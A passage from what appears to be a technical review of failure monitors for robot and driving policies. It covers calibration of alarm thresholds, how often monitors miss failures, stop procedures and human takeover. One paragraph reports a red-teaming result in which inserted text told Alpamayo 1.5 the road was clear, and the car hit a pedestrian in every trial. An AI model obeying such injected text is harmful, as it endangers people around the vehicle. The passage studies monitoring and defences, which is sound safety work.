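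In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, text and motion agreed less often, but the text strongly affected the motion in the expected direction. On an empty road, inserting text about a car ahead made the model brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had traveled 20 m less than without the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper bound because the simulator looks different from the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, which probably makes the model rely less on its cameras.

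Training can also improve the path without improving the explanation. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The paths often got closer to the human driver's even where the explanation stayed the same or got worse. They argue that agreement between text and action is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to reflect the actual decision.

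As with probes, text that doesn't influence the behavior can still be useful if it tracks it. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) provides some evidence that Alpamayo R1's explanations track its driving. The study added noise, fog or lighting changes to the camera images of 1,996 driving scenes and compared the model's output with its output on the clean images. The path moved by 21.8 m when the explanation changed and by 4.1 m when it stayed the same. These distances appear to combine all 64 positions on the path, which would make them about 2.7 m and 0.5 m per position.

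A car in real fog has no clean image for comparison, so this exact test can't run on the road. A changed explanation is also a noisy signal. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations but increased the path's average error by only 5 cm.

A consistency monitor faces a different problem when the text strongly influences the path. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the curb and inserted text telling Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without the inserted text. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials, and with a stopped car blocking the lane, the text had no effect. In the crashes, the path matched the text, so a monitor that only compares the two would probably have missed the error. To catch it, a monitor would have to check the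 text against the scene.

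## Setting the alarm threshold and the meaning of an alarm

A monitor outputs a score, and an engineer has to decide how high the score must be before the robot reacts. A lower threshold catches more failures and catches them sooner, but also interrupts more runs that would have succeeded. Many of the monitors described so far use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from held-out runs and limits the false-alarm rate without assuming a particular distribution of scores.

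### Split conformal calibration

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain the general method in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. For a robot monitor, it has three steps.

1. Collect n successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score that the monitor reached in each one.
3. Sort these n numbers and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉. Here a is the false-alarm rate the engineer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.

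With 19 rollouts and a = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the probability is 2/20, or 10%.

Eight successful rollouts are too few for a 10% limit. The formula sets the threshold at the score ranked ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. Only an infinite threshold then guarantees the limit, and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 10% limit requires at least nine successful rollouts, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

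The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the false-alarm rate from any particular set can be higher. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation. With 19 rollouts, there is a 42% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 10% and an 8% chance that it is above 20%. With 1,000 rollouts, the actual rate is usually between 8% and 12%.

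The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that output random numbers would also meet the 10% limit but would catch only about 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee for failures would require failed runs, which their method is designed not to need.

The guarantee also applies only to runs like those in the calibration set. A new task, a new scene, or further training of the policy can shift the scores, so an engineer who updates the policy should calibrate again. Even on familiar tasks, the guarantee limits only the false alarm rate across all tasks combined. For example, if 90% of successful runs are of one task and never trigger an alarm, and the other 10% are of a second task and always trigger one, the overall rate is still 10%. Setting a separate threshold for each task fixes this, but each task then needs its own calibration runs.

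### Thresholds that change during a run

Scores often rise and fall over a normal run, so a constant threshold can be too strict at one stage and too loose at another. Functional conformal calibration, which SAFE uses, starts from the average score curve of successful runs and adds a margin large enough that a new successful run stays below the resulting threshold from start to finish with probability about 1 − a.

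A simpler method sets a separate threshold at each time step, such as the 90th percentile of the scores at that step. This limits false alarms at each step but not over the whole run, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. In the FIPER results described earlier, this method produced the 35% false-alarm rate, and the functional curve produced the 16% rate. A constant conformal threshold flagged 13% of successful runs but caught only 59% of failures. The target false-alarm rates ranged from 1% to 10%, so the functional curve and the constant threshold both exceeded their targets despite their guarantees, probably because many of the successful test runs took place in changed scenes.

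### Limiting false alarms and misses together

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to limit several error rates at once. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the threshold breaks at least one limit. It accepts the threshold only if the calibration runs provide strong evidence against that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted threshold meets all the limits. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold.

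Podolinsky and colleagues apply this to their failure probe, VLA-TuG, using both successful and failed runs. They require a false-alarm rate of at most α and detection of at least a share β of failures by the time they happen. They test 181 thresholds with δ = 0.1. Because the search has 40 starting points, each test requires a p-value of at most 0.1/40 = 0.0025.

Suppose α is 20% and the calibration set contains 80 successful runs. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would flag 16 of them on average, and the probability that it would flag six or fewer is 0.18%. A threshold that flags six runs therefore passes, but one that flags seven does not, because the probability of seven or fewer is 0.53%. To pass, a threshold can flag at most 7.5% of the calibration runs, well below the 20% limit.

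Podolinsky and colleagues tested the method in 14 trials on LIBERO-X. For each false-alarm limit, they used the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the trials. The last three columns show how often the false-alarm limit held on unseen tasks. The figures for Learn then Test count only trials in which it returned a threshold.

| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Trials with a threshold | Learn then Test | Split conformal | Functional conformal |
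|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none possible | 0 of 14 | none | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

For false-alarm limits of 15% and above, Learn then Test found no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 trials. When it found one, the threshold always met both the false-alarm limit and the early-detection target on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, it met the false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of these trials and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. For the same false-alarm limits, split conformal calibration of the same probe succeeded in at most 21% of trials and functional conformal calibration in at most 29%. These percentages are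 rough because there were few trials and some shared the same unseen tasks.

Most of this advantage seems to come from choosing stricter thresholds. With a 20% limit, Learn then Test produced an average false-alarm rate of 15.5% on unseen tasks and detected 37.0% of failures early. Split conformal calibration with a 10% limit produced a false-alarm rate of 15.6% and detected 35.3% of failures early. An engineer could get much the same behavior by using the simpler method with half the false-alarm limit. Learn then Test also provides a lower limit on early detection and a clear warning when the data can't support the requested rates.

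Podolinsky and colleagues also note that split conformal calibration met its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of trials on familiar tasks. However, the method is only guaranteed to meet the limit on average, and it did so on these tasks, with average false-alarm rates of 9.3% for the 10% limit and 19.2% for the 20% limit.

### Calibrating on deliberately changed runs

Another way to prepare for new conditions is to include them in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, rerun the policy, and use the new runs to train and calibrate a SAFE probe. They then test the probe under further changes, such as clutter, different lighting and new objects. The table shows F1 averaged over nine calibration settings.

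| Policy and test | Alarm on every run | SAFE | Changed runs in calibration | Changed runs in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Changing only the calibration data raised F1 by at most 0.04, and changing the training data helped more in every setting. For π0 on the real robot, every version had a lower F1 than a monitor that always raises an alarm. That monitor would be useless in practice and has a high F1 only because most of those runs failed, but the comparison shows that the probe is far from reliable there.

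Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. Calibration alone increased this area in all four settings, for example from 0.33 to 0.44 for π0 in simulation. In their version, a monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0, so these values aren't comparable with the AUROCs elsewhere, where chance is 0.5.

The method depends on guessing which changes the robot will encounter, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. Some changes affect coverage less than others. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) analyzes a warning method that learns from the states in which a policy makes errors. That method's loss of coverage depends only on how much the distribution of these error states changes. Starting the robot farther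 from the obstacles may hardly affect coverage, while a change in how often each type of failure occurs can affect it.

### How often an alarm is real

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know the chance that the run is really failing. This depends on how often the policy fails in the first place. If q is the share of runs that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

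P(failure | alarm) = qD / (qD + (1 − q)F).

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs. If 5% of runs fail, then out of 1,000 runs, 50 fail and 45 of those trigger an alarm. Of the 950 that succeed, 95 also trigger one, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, are real. If 30% of runs fail, 79% of the same monitor's alarms are real. As a policy improves, a smaller share of alarms are real unless the false-alarm rate also falls. At a 5% failure rate, this monitor's false-alarm rate has to be below 4.7% for most of its alarms to be real.

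Learn then Test limits both D and F, so Podolinsky and colleagues can use this formula to calculate a minimum chance that an alarm is real. With at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection, the minimum was 71% on LIBERO-X, where about 58% of runs failed. For a policy that fails in 5% of runs, the same limits guarantee only 8%.

### False alarms per frame and per run

The false-alarm rate F in this example is measured per run, while studies of driving often measure it per frame. Liang and colleagues set their driving monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe frames. Their simulator runs at 20 steps a second, so at a 5% rate, a monitor that produced a reading at every step would flag an average of one safe frame per second.

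Flagged frames tend to come in bursts, so a driver would hear fewer separate alarms than there are flagged frames. If each burst lasted two seconds, flagging 5% of frames would mean one burst every 40 seconds, or 90 an hour. The rate can also vary between routes. With thresholds fixed in advance, it ranged from 2.7% to 6.4% on new routes.

Even a small false-alarm rate per frame adds up over a run. If errors are independent, keeping false alarms to 10% of 30-second runs at 20 frames a second would require a per-frame rate below 0.018%. Conformal calibration on each run's highest score avoids this problem because it sets the false-alarm rate per run directly.

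A long drive doesn't divide into separate tasks the way manipulation does, so a false-alarm rate per hour is more useful. Change detection theory uses a similar measure. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time until a false alarm when nothing is wrong.

### Debouncing and the cost of waiting

Debouncing means waiting for several high readings before raising an alarm. If a monitor takes f readings a second and requires m high readings in a row, the alarm comes at least (m − 1)/f seconds after the first high reading. Requiring five in a row adds 0.2 seconds at 20 readings a second, but 1.6 seconds for a VLA that plans every 0.4 seconds and gives one reading per plan.

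The delay is longer if the monitor sometimes fails to give a high reading during a real failure. If each frame has an independent 80% chance of a high reading, the first one arrives after 0.06 seconds on average, but getting five in a row takes about half a second.

Debouncing, which here means waiting for five consecutive positive frames before raising an alarm, helps with brief glitches. If errors are independent and occur on 5% of frames, five in a row would occur by chance about once every 47 hours. But if false readings come in two-second bursts, the same rule removes almost none of them, so an engineer should measure its effect on real runs.

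Römer and colleagues compared scores from a single planning step with scores summed over a sliding window. The monitors raised false alarms on most successful runs when they used single-step scores. Summing over a window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

Counting high readings ignores how high each one was. The CUSUM test, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, adds up the strength of the evidence instead. If f_0 is the distribution of readings in normal operation and f_1 the distribution after something has gone wrong, the running total after reading x_t is

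W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log[f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)]).

The total stays near zero in normal operation and tends to climb after a change. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b. In one of the survey's examples, the mean of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. With b = 2, the test detects the change 60 readings later. Lowering b to 1 would make the test react sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at reading 112.

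The survey also gives the shortest delay that any test can achieve when readings are independent and false alarms are rare. It is approximately

|log r| / D(f_1‖f_0),

where r is the false-alarm rate per reading and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. For normally distributed readings whose mean rises by one standard deviation, D is 0.5. At 20 readings a second, allowing one false alarm every 50 seconds (r = 0.001) gives a delay of about 0.7 seconds. Allowing one every 14 hours (r = 0.000001) only doubles it, to 1.4 seconds. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the two delays are four times as long, 2.8 and 5.5 seconds.

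In this idealized case, a clearer score therefore reduces delay much more than a looser false-alarm limit does. Real scores are less favorable because neighboring readings share much of their information and the engineer rarely knows f_1. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) shows the same trade-off in perception. It uses CUSUM to combine noisy detections over several frames, which reduces false alarms but delays detection.

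The acceptable delay depends on the damage done before the alarm. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) deals with attacks on physical systems and sets the threshold by weighing false alarms against the expected damage from late detection. By the same reasoning, a robot carrying boiling water should have a lower threshold than one folding towels.

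### More than two modes

A monitor that reports which mode the policy is in can mistake any mode for any other, so a single detection rate and a single false-alarm rate are not enough to describe its errors. A confusion matrix counts how often each combination of true and reported mode occurs. The numbers in this one are invented.

| True mode | Reported normal | Reported failed grasp | Reported wrong object | Reported unknown |
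|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (900 runs) | 846 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Failed grasp (80 runs) | 8 | 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong object (20 runs) | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The monitor is right in 91% of runs, but it identifies only 6 of the 20 wrong-object runs, and only 6 of its 19 wrong-object reports are correct. The reliability of a report depends on the base rate of the mode it names, and reports of rare modes are the least reliable.

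Some mistakes are also worse than others, so the robot shouldn't always respond to the most probable mode. Suppose the monitor gives a 70% chance that the run is normal, 20% that the grasp has failed and 10% that the robot has the wrong object. Continuing has a loss of 0 in a normal run, 2 after a failed grasp and 50 with the wrong object, while asking a person always has a loss of 3. The expected loss from continuing is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.4, so the robot should ask, even though the run is probably normal. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for their probe, which is to respond to the riskiest of its three most likely failure types.

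Conformal calibration can also produce a set of possible modes instead of a single label. The engineer calibrates a separate threshold for each mode, using runs in which that mode occurred. The monitor reports every mode that fits the current run well enough. For each mode in the calibration data, the set includes the true label in at least 1 − a of runs on average. A set with one mode is a clear answer. If the set contains several, the operator can see which modes the monitor can't distinguish. If it is empty, no known mode fits and the monitor should report "unknown".

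Rare modes are again a problem, because at a = 0.1 each mode needs at least nine calibration examples to have a finite threshold. The calibration sets for LIBERO-X contained 92 to 120 failures, and only 1.5% of GR00T's failures there were failed button presses, so a typical calibration set would contain one or two of them. Without a finite threshold, the monitor would have to include that mode in every prediction set.

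The guarantee doesn't cover modes missing from the calibration data, since a new failure can look enough like a known one to get its label. A separate anomaly detector can catch some of these. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that Learn then Test can calibrate such a detector together with the label sets. This limits both how often the system rejects a familiar input as unknown and how often the set leaves out the correct label.

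## Stopping, recovering or calling a person in manipulation

An alarm helps only if the robot can do something better than continuing. An arm can hold its position, make a controlled stop or cut its power. It can also back away, retry the last step, switch to a fallback controller or ask a person. Each of these can be the wrong choice. Holding still is usually harmless, but an arm that freezes while pouring boiling water will keep pouring.

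### Standard ways to stop

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes.

| Category | How the robot stops | Motor power afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts motor power immediately | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to rest, then the controller cuts power | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to rest | On |

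A category 0 stop gives the least control. With the motors off, the joints keep turning through inertia until the brakes stop them, according to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that the arm can leave its programmed path as it slows, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* warns that category 0 stops can wear out the joint brakes and advises customers to avoid them where possible.

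A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a button, while a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically. In ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, a safety-rated sensor sends a signal to a dedicated input on the controller, which then performs a category 0 or category 1 stop, depending on its settings.

ISO 10218, last revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, its first part sets requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, including their performance and fault detection. It also covers monitored standstill, in which a safety function checks that a robot stays still while its motors are powered. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that a normal stop should be safe in itself, for example by not releasing the load unintentionally,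 and should give operators less reason to misuse the emergency stop.

A learned monitor is hard to fit into this scheme because the monitors described so far miss many failures, and the studies didn't test them as safety functions. An engineer could let such a monitor request a normal stop through the robot's ordinary software and use separate safety-rated sensors to trigger protective stops.

### When cutting power is dangerous

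A gripper that needs power to hold an object will drop it if a stop cuts the power. If the object is a pan of hot oil, dropping it may do more damage than the error that triggered the stop.

Humanoids can fall over, and the draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Existing standards don't fully cover these robots. BSI, the British standards body, points out in the proposal for the new standard that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, which covers some other robots, doesn't apply to industrial settings.

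ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft under review in mid-2026. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, which takes part in the working group. That timeline would put publication around mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home.

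China is at an earlier stage. In December 2026, its industry ministry opened a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua news agency).

A humanoid therefore needs a way to stop with its motors still powered, perhaps by setting down its load and kneeling. This requires a working balance controller, so a monitor has to trigger the stop before the robot is too far off balance.

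### Switching while the fallback can still recover

Control engineers have a standard design for this problem, called the Simplex arrangement. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine. Engineers verify that a simpler fallback controller is safe when it starts from a known set of states, and a switch hands control to the fallback before the machine leaves that set. An alarm raised after the machine has left the set is too late for a verified recovery, even if the failure is still seconds away.

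*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) describes how to automatically build such a system around a neural policy, using a pendulum as the example. The method estimates how the pendulum responds to commands and computes a linear fallback controller. It finds the states from which this controller keeps the pendulum within its safety limits. Finally, it searches for a switching threshold that avoids unnecessary interventions.

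An arm that handles everyday objects is much harder to verify, because engineers rarely have an accurate model of every mug, towel and person around it. A verified fallback for an arm may therefore do little more than brake, and even braking works only from some states. An arm moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it must start braking while the obstacle is farther away than that.

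### A time budget for one arm

Let W be the time from the first sign of trouble that a monitor could detect to the moment of harm. A stop prevents the harm if

detection time + decision time + stopping time ≤ W.

Lead time is the part of W left after detection, so the decision and the stop must both fit within it. If the fallback does more than brake, the stopping time is the time the fallback needs to reach a safe state.

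Suppose a gripper is moving at 0.5 m/s and the first sign of trouble appears when it is 30 cm from a glass, so W is 0.6 seconds. A planning step took 0.12 seconds on the real arm that Podolinsky and colleagues used to test their failure probe, VLA-TuG, and running the policy and the probe took about half of that time. The other figures in this budget are invented.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next planning step, at worst | 0.12 s |
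| Running the policy and the probe | 0.06 s |
| Waiting for a second high reading | 0.12 s |
| Deciding to stop | 0.02 s |
| Braking at 2.5 m/s² | 0.20 s |
| Total | 0.52 s |

The arm stops with 0.08 seconds to spare. It travels 16 cm before it starts braking and 5 cm while braking, which leaves 9 cm between the gripper and the glass.

If stopping requires five high readings instead of two, the gripper travels for another 0.36 seconds, or 18 cm, and hits the glass. It also hits the glass if the policy plans only every 0.4 seconds, as GR00T did in the LIBERO-X simulations. A gentle stop can also take too long to avoid the glass. In ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 controller, a category 1 stop uses the motors to brake and cuts power after about one second. If the arm slowed evenly over that whole second, it would travel 25 cm.

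The lead time in this example is 0.3 seconds. Neither a person nor the video judges described earlier could answer a question that quickly, so the robot has to reach a safe state before asking for help.

### Matching the response to the failure

A mode label lets the robot match its response to the failure, which an alarm alone cannot do. Podolinsky and colleagues propose that the robot stop, retry or hand over to a person, depending on the risk. They also programmed three simple corrections for their simulated robot. After an alarm, the system pauses the policy, applies the correction for the predicted type of failure and then resumes the policy.

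The middle column of the table gives plausible responses for comparison, which nobody has tested as a set.

| Predicted failure | A plausible response | Correction in the VLA-TuG simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Failed grasp | Back away and retry | Move the gripper sideways |
| Wrong destination or bad placement | Keep hold of the object and check the goal | Move the gripper toward the destination |
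| Wrong object | Stop and ask a person | Plan again from the current position |
| Dropped object | Stop, and call a person if it may have broken | Plan again from the current position |
| Stuck robot | Back away, then plan again | Plan again from the current position |

The correction for choosing the wrong object, the most common failure on LIBERO-X, looks weak. A policy that has confidently chosen the wrong object may well choose it again when it replans from the same position.

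In one simulated example, the robot was about to put a bowl in the right-hand compartment of a drainer instead of the left. The probe raised an alarm, the system moved the gripper to the left, and the run succeeded. On the real arm, Podolinsky and colleagues showed a missed grasp of a toy mushroom and a basket that started in an unfamiliar position. Their appendix describes the corrections in the real-arm examples as what an expert would or might do.

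The paper's abstract says this steering improves task success, but its limitations section says the steering is heuristic and was not evaluated. The demonstrations show that a correction can rescue a run, but they don't include success rates with and without steering, or a count of the runs that would have succeeded without an unnecessary correction.

VLA-TuG's labels are usually wrong on unseen tasks, so it would be safer to start with the same response for every type, such as a controlled stop with the gripper closed, and use the label only to choose what to do next.

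### Task success and harm

A response can reduce harm while making the robot less successful. Suppose 80 of 100 runs succeed, and 10 of the 20 failures break something. A monitor stops the robot in time in half of the failures, but also stops 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. If stopping does no damage, successful runs fall from 80 to 72 and breakages from 10 to about 5.

The three experiments below measured task success, not breakages, collisions or injuries. They can't show whether a response makes a robot safer, because a robot may knock over a glass and still complete its task.

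### Calling a stronger policy

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested handing control from a small policy to a larger one during a run. SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, controlled a simulated arm while a probe read the policy's activations. After an alarm, π0.5, with about 4.1 billion parameters, took over at the next chunk boundary for at least three chunks of ten actions each. The system couldn't switch in the first fifth of a run, to avoid disrupting it too early.

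Chen ran each response on the same 700 combinations of task and starting state. Two controls tested whether the timing of the alarms mattered. One used the larger policy about as much, and at similar stages of the run, but without using the probe. The other switched at random steps at the same rate as the probe. Another comparison returned to an earlier checkpoint and let the small policy try again.

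| Response | Success | Failures recovered | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (small policy alone) | 7.7% | none | none |
| Larger policy after an alarm | 15.6% | 10.1% | 10 of 54 |
| Larger policy, ignoring the probe | 9.6% | 4.6% | 17 of 54 |
| Larger policy at random steps | 11.0% | 5.1% | 10 of 54 |
| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 20.5% | 15.5% | not reported |
| Larger policy throughout | 36.0% | 31.9% | not reported |

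Acting on the alarms recovered about twice as many failures as either control, so their timing clearly helped. But retrying with the same small policy worked better than calling the larger one after an alarm, and running the larger policy throughout worked best. Retrying may be harder on a real robot, which can move its arm back but can't undo a spill. When the larger policy was called only after an alarm, it still ran on 38% of steps.

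The system recovered 65 failures (10.1% of all failures) and lost 10 successes (18.5% of all successes). It produced a net gain only because the small policy almost always failed. If those rates stayed the same, the system would lower the success of any policy that already succeeds in more than about 35% of runs. A policy with 80% success would drop to about 67%. The rates would probably differ for a better policy, and 54 successes are a small sample, so this calculation is only a warning. Chen cites a similar result for language models, where a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 triggered interventions that reduced success by 26 percentage points.

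Chance also affects the results, because the simulator can give different outcomes from the same start. When Chen recalculated the results using repeated runs for 212 of the 700 combinations, the typical advantage over the control that ignored the probe fell from 5.4 to 2.5 points, but it remained positive in all 2,000 recalculations.

This system is not a Simplex arrangement in the safety sense, because nobody verified the larger policy, and it failed in 64% of runs when it controlled the robot throughout.

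### Pushing back and trying elsewhere

*ProbeAct*, whose geometric rules for missed grasps and drops appeared earlier, also includes a recovery method. After the first failure, the system pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. If the arm fails again in the same area, the system draws a sphere around that point and keeps the gripper out of it. With c as the center and r as the radius, it defines

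h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²,

which is positive when the gripper position x is outside the sphere. It then changes the policy's proposed movement u as little as possible so that

∇h(x) · u ≥ −γh(x).

The constant γ sets how fast the gripper may approach the sphere. With γ = 1 per second and a radius of 5 cm, a gripper 10 cm from the center may approach at up to 3.75 cm/s. At 6 cm the limit is 0.9 cm/s, and at the border it is zero. Movement around the sphere is not limited. Control engineers call h a control barrier function and often use such functions to prevent collisions. Here it mainly stops the robot from repeating a missed grasp, and the system turns it off while the robot grasps or carries an object.

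Zhang and colleagues' method raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gain, from 31.9% to 40.3%, came when the robot started in an unusual position. The method also helped a policy that had already trained on such disturbances, raising its success rate with unusual starting positions from 28.0% to 32.2%. All these tests were in simulation.

The harm from false alarms is less clear. In one part of the benchmark, with 2,591 tasks, the robot succeeded both with and without the method on 1,643 and failed both times on 724. The method rescued another 151, in 197 steps on average. The remaining 73 may be successes that the interventions spoiled, since the only outcome not listed is success without the method and failure with it, but the paper doesn't confirm this. If so, the method lost about one task for every two it rescued. Data for these tasks may instead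 be missing.

On tasks that succeeded both with and without the method, the method added only 6 steps to an average of 114. The paper reports that the method reduced the average over all tasks from 275 steps to 255, but these averages seem to count no steps for the 73 missing tasks. If those tasks succeeded without the method but failed with it by running to the 600-step limit, the average with the method would be about 272.

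### Asking a question or requesting a takeover

A person can help by clarifying the task or by taking control of the arm. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system that chooses between these options before the robot acts. The policy samples ten action sequences, and a world model predicts the result of each. One vision-language model describes the results in words, and another selects those that fit the instruction, or "none of the above".

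Conformal calibration turns these judgments into a set of acceptable options, designed to include all the correct ones in at least 85% of cases. This guarantee depends on the descriptions matching what the actions would do. If the set contains a single action sequence, the robot executes it. If it contains several, the robot asks a question, such as which bin the person means. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over.

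Yuan and colleagues compared this with two older ways of collecting human corrections for training. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and steps in when necessary. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests a takeover when several trained copies of its policy disagree. The table shows the average share of a run that required human intervention.

| Task | Act, ask or request takeover | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
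|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in a bin (real arm) | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block (real arm) | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulation) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Disagreement between policies seems a poor reason to call a person when a task has several valid solutions. The policies may disagree about how to grasp a cup even though each grasp would work. Harmless commitments cause the same problem for some action monitors.

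The comparison makes questions seem to take very little of the operator's time. Yuan and colleagues counted a question without a takeover as a single step of intervention, however long the answer took. In a run of 300 steps, one question would add only 0.3 percentage points to the intervention rate, even if the operator had to stop other work to answer it. HG-DAgger's rate also leaves out the time a person spends watching the robot without intervening, which may be the method's largest demand on that person.

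Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an earlier system that never asked. Yuan and colleagues then trained a small extra network on the human corrections to learn the difference between the policy's actions and the person's, and used a classifier to determine when to apply it. On the two real tasks, this added another 15 points on ambiguous instructions. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is three more successful runs.

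## Handing over control in autonomous driving

When a monitor in a self-driving car raises an alarm, a person or an automated system has to intervene. A driver in the car may take the wheel, or a remote helper may respond to the car's request for guidance over a mobile network. An automated fallback may instead bring the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop where a crash is unlikely.

The options for handing over control depend on the car's level of automation, as defined by the engineering association SAE. At Level 2 the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond when the car signals for a takeover. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within the area and conditions its makers designed it for. The chipmaker NVIDIA explains in its safety report that after a failure a Level 2 system returns control to the driver, while Level 3 and Level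 4 systems must keep operating safely until they reach a minimal risk condition.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defines take-over time as the time from a request to take over or a visible hazard until the driver first intervenes by braking, steering or pressing a button. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 50 km/h.

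| Condition | Mean take-over time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 38 m |
| Driver not holding a device | 2.54 s | 35 m |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 3.61 s | 50 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 55 m |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s | 42 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 31 m |

Drivers partly adapt to the time they have. In the same study, they took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over with a long time budget than with a short one. The figures for low urgency therefore include some drivers who could have reacted sooner but saw no need to. Practice also helps, since drivers were a second faster the second time they took over. They also seem to respond about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, although few studies tested this.

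These averages probably make drivers look more dependable than they are. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The figures are also group averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may have taken much longer. Engineers have to plan for the slow drivers, and the meta-analysis found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread.

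The first intervention is also weak evidence of how well the person is driving. A driver can press the brake within two seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. *Transition to manual*, a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after automation ended. Zhang and colleagues summarize two earlier reviews of how much warning a driver should get. One judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate.

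### What a warning of about one second allows

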